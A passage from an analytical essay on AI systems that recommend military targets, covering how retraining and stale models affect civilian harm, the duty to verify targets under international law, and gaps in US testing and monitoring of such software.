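Staleness can harm civilians as well as military effectiveness. The system in the invented town at first nominates 80 fighters and 198 civilians. If half of those fighters learn to leave their phones at home, the frozen model will nominate 40 fighters and the same 198 civilians. The share of civilians among its nominees then rises from 71% to 83% without any retraining. Freezing also preserves any error the model had at the start, as it does with the bakers.

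A compromise is to freeze each version while it is in use, build the next one from verified records, and release it only after it passes a test on known look-alikes. This is slower than the daily updates of 2017, and an army under attack might not accept the delay. The delay matters more if the enemy's habits change quickly in the features that the model uses.

Premise 5 is therefore wrong if it means that nothing could restore the distinction. Verified labels would restore it, and the technical part is not difficult. The premise is more plausible if it describes an army that relies on its own approvals and damage assessments. Whether a particular army fits that description depends on practices that are mostly secret, though law and published rules show what an army has to do.

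### The duty to verify a target

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that this duty applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians. The stages run from deciding which groups are lawful targets, through choosing a method and features for recognising their members, to classifying and locating a particular person.

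Wolf's first precaution in choosing the features is to establish the false-positive rate. Without it, a commander cannot judge whether the system and its human reviewers together distinguish well enough between fighters and civilians. If the rate is extremely high and the reviewers do not correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

The definition of that rate matters a great deal. Wolf's examples use the share of proposed targets who are civilians, such as two out of ten. In the invented town that share is 71%, but the statistical false positive rate, the share of all civilians whom the system nominates, is only 2%. An army that gave its lawyers the 2% figure would be telling the truth, but the lawyers could easily misunderstand it.

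An army may weigh military considerations when deciding whether a precaution is "feasible". On Wolf's reading, it must take the precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, such as slower operations or missed fighters. For example, a precaution that halves the errors would spare 20 civilians in every 200 proposed targets if 40 of those targets were civilians, but only one if two were. The army may therefore have to take the precaution in the first case but not in the second.

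Wolf does not draw the consequence for retraining. If a model gets worse with each round of retraining, the law can come to require precautions that were once too burdensome. An error rate that the army measured before the last update describes a model no longer in use, so commanders would need a new measurement to know what the law requires of them.

Wolf also distinguishes two ways a reviewer can catch errors. She can look at the system's own data and judge whether the proposal seems right, or she can check a feature the system has not used. The second can add information only if the feature is relevant. Disputed press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that rated residents of Gaza, describe an analyst who checked only that the proposed target was male. That check would catch a woman the system had nominated by mistake, but not a male baker.

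Wolf considers the rule probably binding on all states as customary law, in wars between states and in civil wars. If so, it binds the United States even though it has not joined the protocol.

### Is repeated assessment compulsory?

Kwik proposes that armies reassess such systems throughout their use. Reviewers would treat each legal approval as provisional, collect data from deployments without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval when they learn something new. He presents this as best practice rather than an existing legal requirement. Article 36 of the protocol demands a legal review in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, and he finds it difficult to derive a duty to keep reviewing after adoption from those words. Lawyers also disagree about whether the article covers decision support systems.

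Many existing rules call for a new review when somebody modifies a system. Kwik objects that an army may discover a dangerous flaw that was there from the start, which would not trigger a review under these rules. Retraining does change the system, but in steps so small that it is unclear which should trigger a review.

Kwik argues that commanders must act on a risk once they know of it. They might stop using the system, gather more intelligence before each attack, or use it only in places without civilians. But he acknowledges that a commander's inaction is not unreasonable if the risk was not yet foreseeable. On its own, this would give an army a reason not to look for errors. Wolf's position largely removes that reason, because it makes measuring the error rate part of the duty to verify, at least where measurement is feasible.

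Kwik concedes that tracking civilian harm after every attack takes staff and surveillance aircraft away from other work. He suggests building some of the monitoring into the software, which could log every input and output for later analysis. The log would also supply most of the origin marks described above, but someone would still have to add the true status of the people in it.

### American testing rules and their recent changes

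Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic testing. It also requires a new review if changes to a system's algorithms or intended operating environment take it substantially outside what officials approved. Many small updates might each be too minor to trigger that review.

The larger problem is that the directive covers weapon systems. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, concludes in *The End of the Loop* that software that only nominates targets falls outside the directive and has no publicly visible governance. DiNapoli cites three programs from a 2020 exercise that combined sensor data, generated target coordinates and matched targets with weapons. None counted as a weapon system. Instruction 5000.89 separately sets general testing requirements for the programs the Pentagon buys, and classified rules may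 also exist.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks such testing, has shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned that flaws could reach troops undetected, but did not identify a case of this happening.

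*GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies* (Jamison, December 2025) reported GAO's finding that Pentagon policy omitted several practices of leading companies, including iterative testing and continuous feedback from users. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reported that the policies for buying software did include some of these practices. A target recommender bought as software might therefore face better rules than one bought as part of a larger weapons program.

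The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive testing rules not set by statute, and called for adopting leading commercial models within 30 days of release, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. An army could test a new model on look-alikes within 30 days if it already had a verified set, but it would struggle to build one in that time.

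In early 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for a tool that would continuously test and monitor AI models, including how well people and models work together, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. The request does not show that the tool exists or that target recommenders will have to pass its tests.

The most direct evidence on monitoring comes from a GAO survey published on 14 October 2026. The auditors questioned ten officials, each responsible for one AI project, including tools that identify targets. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. A 2021 Pentagon memo encourages such monitoring but does not require it. The survey covered only ten of more than 300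 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The answers still matter for premise 5, because errors from retraining would appear only after deployment, too late for a pre-release test to detect them.
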